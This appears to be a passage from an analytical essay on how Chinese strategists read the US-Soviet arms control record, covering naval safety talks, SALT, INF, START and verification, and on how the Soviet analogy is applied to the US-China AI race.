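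Zhou traces the same disagreement through decades of naval talks. The Chinese term *an quan* can mean "safety" or "security". American officers wanted to discuss safety, such as how far apart ships and aircraft should stay, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss security, meaning American surveillance near China's coast and naval patrols in the South China Sea. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away."

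This answer reflects a fear that safety measures encourage provocation. To see when that fear would be justified, we can multiply the number of encounters by the risk in each one, which gives the expected number of accidents. In the table, an agreement halves the risk per encounter, and the United States may or may not respond by operating near China more often.

| Situation | Encounters a year | Risk in each | Expected accidents a year |
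|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Agreement, same American activity | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Agreement, American activity doubles | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| American forces stay away | 0 | – | 0 |

There is not much sign that danger limits American operations near China. In 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided off China's coast, killing the Chinese pilot, and the United States resumed its flights the next month. Zhou cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, or roughly one every four days, and the flights continued throughout. If risk hardly affects how often the Americans come, China gains little by refusing to reduce it. Refusing would make more sense if halving the danger of each encounter led the United States to double its activity, because China would then have as many accidents as before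 and twice as many unwelcome visits.

Another Chinese objection, which is harder to answer, is that rules for meeting safely near China's coast imply that American forces may be there, which is the point in dispute. The superpowers had less of this problem because, as Stimson notes, their ships and aircraft met all over the world. The rules of 1972 protected both navies in much the same way. Most of the worrying encounters between China and the United States happen close to areas that China controls or claims, so a similar agreement would mainly make American operations safer. Even Zhou, who favours more hotlines and direct contact between pilots, includes ending or at least reducing American "freedom of navigation" patrols among his 16 proposals.

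This dispute has little to do with the Soviet collapse, because the Chinese government would object to foreign surveillance off its coast even if it had never studied the collapse.

### Political relations before technical safety

China and the United States already have many ways to talk. China-US Focus lists regular consultations on defence policy, maritime safety, arms control and cybercrime, among others, and the two defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008. But Beijing often stops using these channels when relations are bad.

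In November 2021 Biden and Xi discussed nuclear risks, and the White House said they had agreed to look at starting talks on strategic stability. Almost three years later there had been little progress, and Chinese officials were saying more and more clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship first. Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, finds that for Chinese leaders a stable relationship means above all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with it and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. American officials want to reduce the risk of nuclear war while the rivalry goes on, but Chinese officials doubt that the risk can be separated from the rivalry.

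Someone who thinks this way sees dialogue as part of a good relationship and will withhold it when the other side behaves badly. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety. In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

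The Cold War record gives this approach some support. Ge observes that confidence-building measures multiplied during the détente of the 1970s, when the superpowers held five summits, and stalled when relations soured under Reagan. But in 1963, limited safety measures came before political relations improved. The first hotline agreement dates from June of that year, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and several years before détente. Yu argues that the shock of the crisis led the two countries to a basic understanding that they must never fight a nuclear war, and that the agreements of 1963 helped make détente possible.

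The United States has interrupted contacts for political reasons too. The Chinese specialist writing for Brookings recalls that China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s, and that Washington then withdrew its offer of a return visit. At the end of the decade, a congressional report accusing China of stealing weapon designs ended exchanges between the two countries' laboratories. In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration had strategic stability removed from the agenda of an annual conference. Chinese organisers still worry that Washington will obstruct the next exchange.

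Zhou reports that the cancelled talks resumed after 2022 and that the Chinese and American commanders responsible for the South China Sea spoke by video in 2024, which he welcomed as new. Such communication can grow without agreement on larger political questions, as it did between Washington and Moscow. But Zhao also finds that China's nuclear policy specialists, who know most about how the superpowers reduced the risk of war, have lost influence over policy as Xi has gathered power and decisions have become more secretive.

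## What Chinese strategists concluded from US–Soviet arms control

In December 2013 the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences published a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. Thirty-five military scholars wrote the book, which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considers authoritative (*China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, 2015). The scholars describe arms control as a "struggle" in which nuclear powers, especially the largest, protect their superiority and try to limit or weaken their opponents' forces.

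The group's translated excerpts, *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), show that the authors also see benefits in arms control. They say it helps prevent nuclear war, limits the damage if one breaks out, and saves money. They call it an important trend that suits China's own nuclear policy, and they want China to do its share. "Struggle" (*douzheng*) is a common Party term for political contests of all kinds, so the word doesn't imply a refusal to negotiate.

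The paper's caution is mostly about timing. It argues that because China's nuclear force is "relatively small and weak", any limit would affect China more than a superpower. It advises China not to act hastily while it is unsure of its opponents' motives or cannot predict the consequences. Because bargaining power rests on actual nuclear strength, the paper recommends that China build up its forces first and prepare for serious talks later. It doesn't specify how strong China would have to be.

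The translated passages mention the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers that raced each other to a balance of terror and then had to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. They do not present it as a victim of arms control.

### How the suspicion hardened

*Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Contemporary China*, is the most systematic study of these views. It traces how Chinese assessments of arms control changed over about a decade. The method is good for showing which arguments circulate among strategists and how they develop, but less useful for judging how many officials believe them.

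Hiim and Trøan report that many Chinese strategists see American calls for arms control as a trap meant to lock in American nuclear superiority, undermine China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. This suspicion was already strong in Barack Obama's first years as president, when he called for a world without nuclear weapons. China's leaders politely supported the idea, while Chinese experts dismissed it as "hollow talk" and pointed out that the United States was modernising its arsenal. They worried that agreements between Washington and Moscow would increase the pressure on China to join, and that demands for openness would expose its small force.

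Chinese attitudes hardened under Donald Trump. Many Chinese analysts thought he proposed three-way talks so that he could blame China if New START collapsed. When the United States left the INF Treaty and accused Russia of cheating, Chinese officials called the accusation a pretext for deploying new missiles in Europe and Asia. Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in the army's newspaper that the withdrawal was "entirely logical", because Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. American administrations gave much the same reason for leaving. China welcomed Joe Biden's decision to extend New START but remained suspicious.

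These complaints are all about American policy since 2009, so a Chinese strategist could make them without having any opinion on why the Soviet Union fell.

The distrust is also much older than the Soviet collapse. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) traces it to the 1963 test-ban treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to get China to join before it had tested a bomb. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025) reports that after China's first test in 1964, its government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly. Wu adds that when China signed a complete test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. In his view, the ban froze that gap and left China with less reliable weapons and fewer new designs.

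In 1963 Moscow sided with the powers that wanted to restrain China. The original Chinese grievance was therefore that the two superpowers had worked together to use arms control against a weaker country.

### A claim without a Chinese source

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading PLA strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening Moscow's position and contributing to its decline. He uses this claim to argue that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith over AI. McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council.

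In the same sentence, McGuire says that PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. This matches *The Science of Military Strategy*, and his wording is almost the same as Hiim and Trøan's description of the book. He names no author, title or date for his claim about Soviet concessions, and nothing in the translated excerpts from the 2013 book supports it. Without a Chinese original, that claim is evidence only of what McGuire believes about the PLA.

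The claim is plausible because some Chinese writers have made parts of it. Ge Jun, a PLA officer who studied confidence-building measures, criticises Gorbachev for conceding too much. Li Shenming, who made the Party's films on the collapse, accuses Gorbachev of selling out Soviet interests. But Li is a Party theorist, not a military strategist. And according to CSIS's summary of Ge's article, Ge still wants Beijing to pursue confidence-building measures.

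### Kissinger's inspection clause

Wu Riqiang's 2021 article, the main Chinese study of the negotiations themselves, provides plenty of evidence for the suspicious view. Wu writes that one purpose of arms control is to limit the opponent's forces, keep one's own, and steer the competition towards fields where one has the advantage.

His best example comes from the start of the talks that led to the 1972 agreements. Officials in Washington prepared four options, which differed in how they treated offensive missiles, missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs).

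| Option | Offensive missiles | Defence sites per side | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large defences | Capped at the current US total | 12 | Allowed |
| Small defences | Capped at the current US total | 1, for the capital | Allowed |
| MIRV ban | Capped at the current US total | 1, for the capital | Banned |
| Deep cuts | Greatly reduced | 1 | Allowed |

The Pentagon wanted large missile defences, which would have stopped the Soviet build-up without requiring US concessions. Kissinger wanted small defences but faced American calls for more disarmament. He advised Nixon to first offer Moscow either a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) or deep cuts, and added a demand for on-site inspection because he knew the Soviet leaders would refuse it. They refused, and the two sides then reached an agreement along the lines Kissinger wanted.

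When the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target), it attached a demand for inspection that it wanted Moscow to refuse. A Chinese official who reads about this has reason to ask whether the United States will also want its next demand for inspection to be refused. But the demand was aimed mainly at Kissinger's critics at home, and Moscow didn't want a ban either, since it was about to start testing its own MIRVs. The United States had tested them first and might have expected to benefit from keeping them legal, yet within a few years American officials were alarmed at how many warheads the large Soviet missiles could carry.

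### The campaign against heavy missiles

The Soviet Union had bigger land-based missiles than the United States. The SS-18 had seven times the throw-weight (the load a missile can carry to its target) of the American Minuteman III. As Soviet missiles became more accurate, American planners feared that a surprise attack could destroy all American land-based missiles. A president would then have to choose between surrendering and attacking Soviet cities with less accurate weapons, knowing that American cities would be hit in return.

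Wu shows that American negotiators tried to limit these heavy missiles in one agreement after another:

- SALT I prohibited the conversion of silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones.
- SALT II set limits within limits, so that Moscow could in practice replace land-based missiles with submarine-launched ones but not the reverse.
- START I halved the number of SS-18s and banned new types of heavy missile.
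- START II, signed after the Soviet collapse, would have abolished all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

These limits clearly served American interests. They also made a surprise attack less attractive, because heavy missiles with many warheads give an advantage to whoever shoots first. If two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads per missile, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, the side that strikes first can use 20 missiles to destroy all 100 of the other's and still have 80 left. If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys only 50 and has none left, while its victim still has 50.

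The United States and the Soviet Union were both safer when neither was tempted to attack, so Moscow could have good reasons to accept a limit that Washington had proposed out of self-interest. A strategist who asks only which side gains more from a clause will miss this shared benefit.

American critics, meanwhile, were convinced that Moscow was winning the negotiations. Paul Nitze, who had left the US delegation in protest, calculated that the framework agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 would give the Soviet Union twice the total throw-weight of the United States. Senator Henry Jackson was so angry about the unequal numbers in SALT I that he made the Senate demand equality in all future agreements. To win his support, Nixon promised to purge the government's arms control agency. Its staff fell from 219 to 162 in seven months, and by early 1974 only four of its 17 senior officials remained.

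Wu's account of American politics may also help to explain why the United States modernises its nuclear arsenal while agreeing to arms control treaties, which Chinese analysts often take as proof of bad faith. Ratifying a treaty requires two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents have to win over some hawks, and they usually do it by funding new nuclear weapons.

### Moscow's retreat over SDI

Missile defence worried the Soviet side as heavy missiles worried the Americans. After Reagan announced SDI in 1983, the two governments disagreed about how much testing the ABM Treaty allowed. Moscow insisted on negotiating medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and space weapons together, so that it would not have to cut its missiles while the United States developed a shield against those that remained. The disagreement over SDI tests prevented a deal at Reykjavik in 1986. Moscow then gradually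 stopped making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI, and signed the INF Treaty and START I without any new limit on the programme.

Moscow gave up less than it seems when it stopped tying missile cuts to limits on SDI, although this looks like the most serious Soviet concession. The ABM Treaty was still in force, and SDI had produced nothing the United States could deploy. In the summer of 1987, months before the INF Treaty, the Soviet leadership had also approved inexpensive countermeasures in case a shield ever appeared. Gorbachev could reasonably conclude that SDI was too distant a threat to justify blocking missile cuts.

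The weakness of that decision became clear only after the Soviet Union collapsed. When Russia's parliament ratified START II, it made the treaty's entry into force depend on the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which let it keep its heavy missiles with multiple warheads. In the New START talks, Russia again asked for limits on missile defence. It got a sentence in the preamble about the connection between offence and defence, but nothing binding. It could only declare that it might withdraw if American defences became a threat.

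Chinese strategists today are in roughly the same position as Soviet negotiators in 1985. Hiim and Trøan find that these strategists have long considered American missile defence the greatest threat to China's ability to retaliate, and conclude that a deal covering only nuclear weapons is almost impossible. The main practical lesson Chinese strategists should take from the Soviet record is to secure binding treaty limits on missile defence before destroying any missiles, because a government can leave a treaty after a few months' notice but replacing destroyed missiles takes years.

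### Did the treaties weaken Moscow?

Readers can check the claim that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet decline by looking at what each agreement required and when it took effect.

| Agreement | What Moscow gave up | What Moscow gained | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Further growth in its missile force | 2,347 missiles, against 1,710 for the United States | From 1972 |
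| ABM Treaty | A nationwide defence of its own | A ban on the American shield it feared | 1972 to 2002 |
| INF Treaty | More than twice as many missiles as the United States destroyed | Removal of American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory | 1988 to 2019 |
| START I | Half its SS-18s | Equal ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers | From December 1994 |

The 1972 agreements are hard to describe as a Soviet defeat. The freeze restrained the Soviet Union more, because only the Soviets were still adding missiles, but they already had more than the United States and little use for another few hundred. In return, the ABM Treaty strictly limited American missile defence. The only American site the treaty allowed became operational in October 1975 and closed four months later.

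The INF Treaty is better evidence for the concession argument. Reagan first proposed that the Soviet Union destroy missiles it had already deployed and that the United States, in exchange, not deploy its own. Moscow rejected this and walked out of the talks in 1983. Gorbachev then gave way step by step. He agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count, offered at Reykjavik to keep only 100 medium-range warheads, none of them in Europe, and in April 1987 accepted the destruction of all medium-range missiles. This was close to Reagan's original demand, although by then the United States also had missiles to destroy.

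Even so, the exchange made some military sense for Moscow. Gorbachev gave up more weapons than Reagan, but in return the United States gave up missiles in Germany that could hit the Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet SS-20s could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

START I set the same limits for both sides, so the side with more weapons had to cut more. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had proposed that both sides halve their strategic weapons, and the American negotiators objected that this would leave the Soviet Union with more. If one side has 12,000 warheads and the other 10,000, halving leaves them with 6,000 and 5,000. An equal ceiling of 6,000 requires the larger side to give up 6,000 warheads and the smaller side 4,000. But START I took effect three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, so its cuts cannot have contributed to the collapse.

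The INF Treaty is therefore the only agreement that made Moscow destroy large numbers of modern weapons while the Soviet Union still existed. The Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads afterwards, and nobody attacked it. The concession argument would require evidence that losing some medium-range missiles damaged the Party's hold on power. The retreat may have humiliated Soviet officers or convinced foreign governments that Gorbachev would yield on other matters, but such effects are much harder to demonstrate than those of nationalism, free elections and the loss of Eastern Europe.

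The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 supports a different complaint, that Washington may abandon an agreement once it no longer needs it. Official Chinese criticism of such withdrawals has become sharper only recently. The Jamestown Foundation compared the government's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found that only the latest repeatedly blames unilateral withdrawals. The 2005 paper came out three years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so the change is probably due more to later events, such as the end of the INF Treaty in 2019.

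### Wu's case for the treaties

Wu draws a conclusion favourable to arms control from the same history, though he does not think it is always good for a country. In his view, building weapons and limiting them are both ways to protect national interests, and a government can do too much of either. An excessive build-up burdens the economy and frightens other countries into building more. A treaty harms a country that concedes too much for it.

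Wu thinks the choice between confrontation and restraint should depend on what the opponent wants. If it is determined to expand whatever the risk, it will treat concessions as weakness, and confrontation works best. If it wants to keep what it has, building more weapons starts an unnecessary race, and restraint and communication work better. Wu admits that judging the opponent's intentions is the hardest part, and thinks governments are usually too pessimistic. For example, American intelligence predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles the following year. In September 1961, satellites showed that it had between 10 and 25.

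Wu therefore values verification mainly because it can teach each side enough about the other to stop planning for the worst, though catching cheating also matters. He thinks well-designed transparency is more important than the exact number of weapons a treaty removes. Seven former commanders of American nuclear forces made a similar argument for New START in 2010, telling senators that its inspections provided knowledge of Russian forces that satellites could not replace.

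The Soviet Union was slow to accept openness about its military forces. During the SALT talks it refused to give the United States any data about them, so the negotiators worked from American figures and used American code names for Soviet missiles. When an American general put up a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not allowed to know such things.

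The United States and the Soviet Union had to be more open with each other as the treaties became more demanding. Each side could verify SALT I by using satellites to count silos. SALT II also limited improvements to missiles. To check this, each side needed to read data from the other's test flights, so both promised not to encrypt data in ways that would prevent it. START I limited the number of warheads, and verifying that required inspectors on the ground.

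Negotiations over nuclear testing followed a similar path. From the late 1950s the two sides argued over how many inspections a complete ban would need and whether a country could veto them. They came very close to agreement, but the talks failed when a four-power summit in Paris collapsed. The 1963 treaty avoided on-site inspections by banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which left underground tests legal. Agreements in the 1970s capped the size of underground explosions, but the US Senate refused to ratify them because it considered the checks inadequate. In 1988 each country let the other bring instruments to a nuclear test on its territory. They then wrote new monitoring rules, and the 1970s agreements came into force in December 1990.

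Wu wants China to learn from this before it has to negotiate. He recommends that it publish the approximate number of its warheads, the names of all its nuclear missiles and most of its long-range missile tests, while keeping technical details and operating procedures secret. He calls this "strategic transparency and tactical ambiguity". *The Science of Military Strategy* recommends ambiguity about the size of the force as well, on the grounds that an opponent who has to guess will be more cautious, but Wu thinks excessive secrecy weakens deterrence.

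Wu also wants China to draft its own proposals. American and Soviet leaders usually settled the framework of an agreement first, including which weapons it would cover and how each side would check compliance, and their delegations then worked out the details. A country without its own framework has to negotiate over another country's. Wu's list of subjects for a Chinese draft begins with the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, a link that Moscow gave up in the 1980s.

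The government has followed little of this advice. Commercial satellites, not official announcements, revealed the three missile silo fields that China was building. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, warns that the 2025 white paper may disappoint anyone who hoped for detailed information about the arsenal.

### Why inspection is harder for China

Wu does not want China to copy American and Soviet inspections. China's deterrent relies on hiding its weapons and moving them around, and he thinks inspections of that kind would undermine it. START I covered even the Soviet Union's road-mobile missiles. A superpower with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still have enough left after an attack, but a country with a few hundred would have far fewer left.

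Hiding which of its new silos contain missiles makes China harder to attack, but it also gives the United States a reason to build more weapons. Wu puts the number of silos at 320. If only 120 contained missiles and an attacker needed two warheads for each silo, it would need 640 warheads if it could not tell which silos were full, but 240 if inspectors had found out. Without that information, however, cautious American planners will assume that all 320 are full and, in this example, prepare for 200 missiles that do not exist.

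Inspectors can count mobile missiles at a base in peacetime without learning where the missiles would go in a crisis. Whether China could accept such visits depends on the details, so Wu wants Chinese experts to study verification technology now. He also suggested that China ask to observe US–Russian inspections, but that opportunity ended when New START expired in February 2026.

Counting rules are another difficulty, because the US–Russian treaties counted warheads on deployed missiles, while China has traditionally stored most of its warheads separately. Rust puts China's deployed warheads in 2025 at only 24, and Wu puts its total at about 600. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so China could have signed it without giving up anything. A useful limit on China would have to cover stored warheads, so inspectors would need access to some of its most secret sites.

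### Distrust without rejection

China distrusts American motives but still supports arms control, on terms that suit a country with a small arsenal. In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government wrote of an "urgent need to reinvigorate multilateral arms control". As Rust explains, Beijing supports a complete ban on nuclear tests and a proposed treaty to end production of material for bombs, and regularly calls for an agreement that no nuclear power will use the weapons first. It refuses to consider cutting its own arsenal until the United States and Russia have cut theirs.

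Other Chinese specialists share Wu's favourable view of the Cold War treaties. In a Toda Peace Institute paper, Wu Chunsi writes that the INF Treaty gave the superpowers the "basic trust" they needed for further reductions, and she regrets its end. Zhao (2020), the Carnegie nuclear policy specialist, argues that arms control could help China prevent future threats, and that joining some measures would be worth serious effort if it helped preserve US–Russian arms control.

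In his 2025 article, Wu Riqiang distinguishes between limits on weapons and measures that reduce the risk of war. He considers limits unrealistic while China's forces remain far smaller than those of the superpowers. That gap is a much weaker reason to refuse notification of missile launches or regular talks about nuclear risks, because neither would require China to give up any weapons. Wu attributes China's refusal to a tradition of putting a survivable force and secrecy ahead of reassuring others. He thinks Chinese strategists will not see risk reduction as a shared interest until they are confident that their weapons could survive an American attack.

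Rust hopes that a larger arsenal will give them this confidence. It may, though China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025 without leading to an agreement. Confidence also depends on what the United States does, and Wu points out that Washington is discussing more warheads aimed at China's silos and building a larger missile defence. He wants the United States to show restraint and accept that each country can destroy the other. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) offers a more modest approach, in which the two countries stop trying to change each other's thinking about security and look for small steps that each considers useful for its own reasons.

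## How the Soviet example is applied to the AI race

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on AI data centres in the United States. The plan will seem familiar to anyone who believes that Reagan ruined the Soviet Union by announcing an expensive programme. A richer rival has announced enormous spending on a technology that may not work as promised, and China has to decide how much to spend in response.

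The Soviet comparison can support either the conclusion that China may be in danger of overspending, as the Soviet Union supposedly did, or the conclusion that the United States may be exhausting itself. Chinese readers can easily find the claim about the United States, often in translations of Western authors. Warnings that China might overspend are milder, and the clearest of them is not based on the Soviet example.

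### Stargate and Star Wars

*AI的5000亿美元* (Wolfenstein, 2025) directly compares Stargate with SDI in Chinese, but Wolfenstein is German, and the article appeared on a German website whose Chinese version reads like a machine translation and in places still uses the German abbreviation for AI. He calls SDI a failure and thinks Stargate could go the same way, because both combined grand promises with geopolitical rivalry and underestimated risks. He cites an MIT study that forecast AI would add only about 1% to GDP over ten years. The danger in his comparison is that the United States will waste its money. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an English-language Project Syndicate article that Karman Lucero wrote in Connecticut, also compares SDI and the Soviet economy with today's rivalry.

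*美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025) examines what Stargate means for China without mentioning SDI or the Soviet Union. Li and Yang work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and wrote the paper as part of research that the science ministry had commissioned. They expect Stargate to bring tighter export controls, stronger American competitors and a fight over talented researchers, but they also see it as a model. They want China to spend more on basic AI research, build more computing infrastructure and attract Chinese experts home from abroad.

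Li and Yang also make Stargate look more like SDI than it was. They report that three companies are paying for it, yet they credit it with new laws, ethics rules, a system of regulation and the same priority as a defence project. An official who relied on their article would think that Washington had launched a state programme, which would be a good argument for China to launch one in reply. The four scientists who wrote to Deng Xiaoping in 1986 had similarly used foreign programmes, including SDI, to argue for a Chinese one.

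Three other Chinese articles from 2025, by Di Dongsheng, by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, and by Cai Cuihong, discuss the AI rivalry at length and do not mention SDI either. Chinese writers therefore seem to rarely compare the AI rivalry with SDI, though this sample of four articles is small and excludes restricted publications.

### The claim that America is exhausting itself

Di is a deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks to officials at the planning agency and the foreign ministry. In his September 2025 article *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality. American companies, he writes, are investing heavily in general-purpose models in the hope of a sudden breakthrough that may never come. He compares Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman and says that companies that depend on paying customers sell it to mines,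 ports, hospitals and factories. He expects the American AI bubble to burst by 2030.

Di compares the AI boom to the internet boom of the late 1990s, which suggests a much milder outcome than the Soviet one. The Nasdaq index lost more than 70% of its value when that bubble burst, but as Di says, the internet brought the United States enormous economic advantages. A financial crash can ruin investors and still leave a country with a technology it goes on to dominate. Di was also writing before the advances of 2026, which have made his doubts about general-purpose models harder to defend.

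Two Western versions of the argument appeared in Chinese in 2026 on Huxiu, a business news site. *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* translates an article by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who advised the US defence secretary under Reagan. Allison thinks the United States is staking its economy on beating China at AI. He warns that if productivity does not rise as expected, the crash could be worse than those of 2000 and 2008 and could disrupt American defence plans.

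The other translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”，中美将重演帝国兴衰？* (2026), comes closer to the exhaustion argument. It presents an essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral student Lisa Klaassen and the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. They argue that empires decline more often from the cost of maintaining themselves than from attack. They say a great power can afford two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. In 2024, they note, the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. They apply the warning to China as well, where state banks and debt pay for much of the investment. The Chinese editors reject the description of China as an empire but recommend the essay as a guide to Western thinking.

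Chinese readers get this argument from Americans, as they got much of the story about Reagan and the Soviet economy from American books. Chinese media add their own commentary. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China won the AI race nothing else would matter, and that even America's huge defence budget could not protect it. In *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用*, Phoenix's AI research institute (2026) contrasted his anxiety with China's calm construction of data centres in its thinly populated north and northwest. The headline of a China.com article, *AI把美国逼进死局了吗* (2026), translates as "Has AI forced the United States into a dead end?"

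Such commentary is weak evidence of official thinking, but Bessent's remark does fit the exhaustion argument. A government that believes it would lose everything by coming second will find it hard to stop spending. His remark suggests that the United States is in that position, which the argument usually assigns to the Soviet Union.

### Su and Jia on false analogies

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think the whole comparison with the Cold War is misleading. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy") argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as another nuclear technology or relations between China and the United States as another Cold War (Su and Jia, 2025). The article appeared in a Chinese academic journal of international politics and has no official standing, although a state fund for young researchers supported it.

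They accept that AI and nuclear technology have things in common. Both have civilian and military uses, both could cause disasters, and both arrived during a rivalry between great powers. But they think the differences matter more, and set them out in a table, which reads in summary:

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A few controlled sites and a limited range of uses | Open source and loosely organised developers, so it spreads more easily |
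| Risks | Well defined; regulators know what the danger is but not where it lies | Scattered and uncertain; nobody knows in advance what the dangers are or where they will appear |
| Control | A strong central authority | Many overlapping institutions, with rules that differ between countries |

Su and Jia argue that people compare AI to nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time, which does not make the two similar. They also question the theory that the country with the leading technology becomes the leading power. Electricity took about 50 years to raise productivity noticeably, so a country may gain more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it first.

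Su and Jia argue that treating AI like the bomb has three harmful effects. It reinforces the belief that AI will transform everything. It turns AI into a security matter, which encourages secrecy and discourages the open sharing that helped the technology advance. And it draws so much attention to AI that other fields lose money and talent. Su and Jia do not object to AI's current priority, but they point out that many people doubted its importance before 2022, and that nobody can predict the next decisive technology either. Since breakthroughs often need decades of investment, a country that puts everything into AI could miss the next one.

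This is the closest any of the four articles comes to warning that China could overspend. Unlike in the exhaustion argument, the loss does not depend on American deception or on total spending. China could comfortably afford its AI programme and still regret what it had neglected. Suppose a country spends 3% of GDP on research and moves a third of that into AI. Its total spending has not changed, but the other fields together have lost a third of their money.

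Su and Jia argue that the Cold War analogy wrongly reduces today's world to two hostile blocs. The Soviet Union and the United States hardly traded with each other, whereas the Chinese and American economies depend on each other, and many other countries matter too. Su and Jia fear that talk of a race that China or America must win could itself produce an arms race. They also accuse American hawks of using the Cold War to support policies they already want, rather than sincerely learning from it. The same suspicion should apply to Chinese officials and companies that cite an American programme when they ask for money.

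Su and Jia's view of AI as open and hard to control fits small models, which spread easily, better than it fits the most capable ones. Those need very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Su and Jia acknowledge that computing power became a bottleneck when large language models arrived. In that respect, the most advanced AI resembles nuclear technology more than their table suggests.

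### Interdependence and the fear of falling behind

In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, develops the point about interdependence by asking whether AI makes war between a rising power and an established one more likely, as Allison's theory of the "Thucydides trap" implies. Cai argues that AI raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others, and that the result is "symbiotic rivalry", in which two countries compete fiercely inside a system that neither can leave.

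The clearest example is the chip industry, in which no country can make everything alone. American companies lead in chip design and software, a Dutch company makes the most advanced production machines, Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the best chips, and China is the largest market. When Washington blocks sales to China, American companies lose revenue that could have paid for research. The United States faced no such loss in its arms race with the Soviet Union, which never bought missiles from American companies.

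Yet Cai wants China to reduce this dependence and recommends more work on domestic chips and models, which is understandable given the pressure from Washington. The website of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, quotes Cai as saying that three successive US administrations have treated China as America's main competitor in AI. But if both governments become less dependent, the restraint Cai describes will weaken.

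Cai also gives a reason to race that did not apply to missile defence. A country that leads in AI can use its computing power, data and models to build better models, so its lead may grow by itself. Cai thinks the balance of power could therefore shift within a few years. Moscow could wait to see whether SDI worked while preparing cheap countermeasures, but a government that believes an AI lead compounds will be much less willing to wait.

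### What Chinese military writers recommend

Military authors took this fear seriously well before ChatGPT. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study in Lancaster University's online archive, covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The articles were published between 1988 and 2022, and most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

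Some authors call military AI a "necessary" choice for armies everywhere, despite doubts about its safety and reliability. The authors overwhelmingly urge China to act quickly. Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The authors mostly want to narrow the American lead and say little about overtaking the United States.

Interest was minimal until 2015, when Chinese strategists began to react to the "Third Offset", a Pentagon plan to preserve America's military advantage through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which shocked the Chinese public and the army. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University warned that year, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

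When Washington announced that it would compete in areas where the United States was strong, the army's experts replied that China must compete there too. The exhaustion argument depends on a rival responding in much this way, and the Soviet weapons designers who welcomed SDI had reacted similarly. The study quotes a rare exception, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hastily adopting AI based on vague ideas of what it can do would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They worried that AI might make the army less effective, and the study reports no author who feared that it would bankrupt the country.

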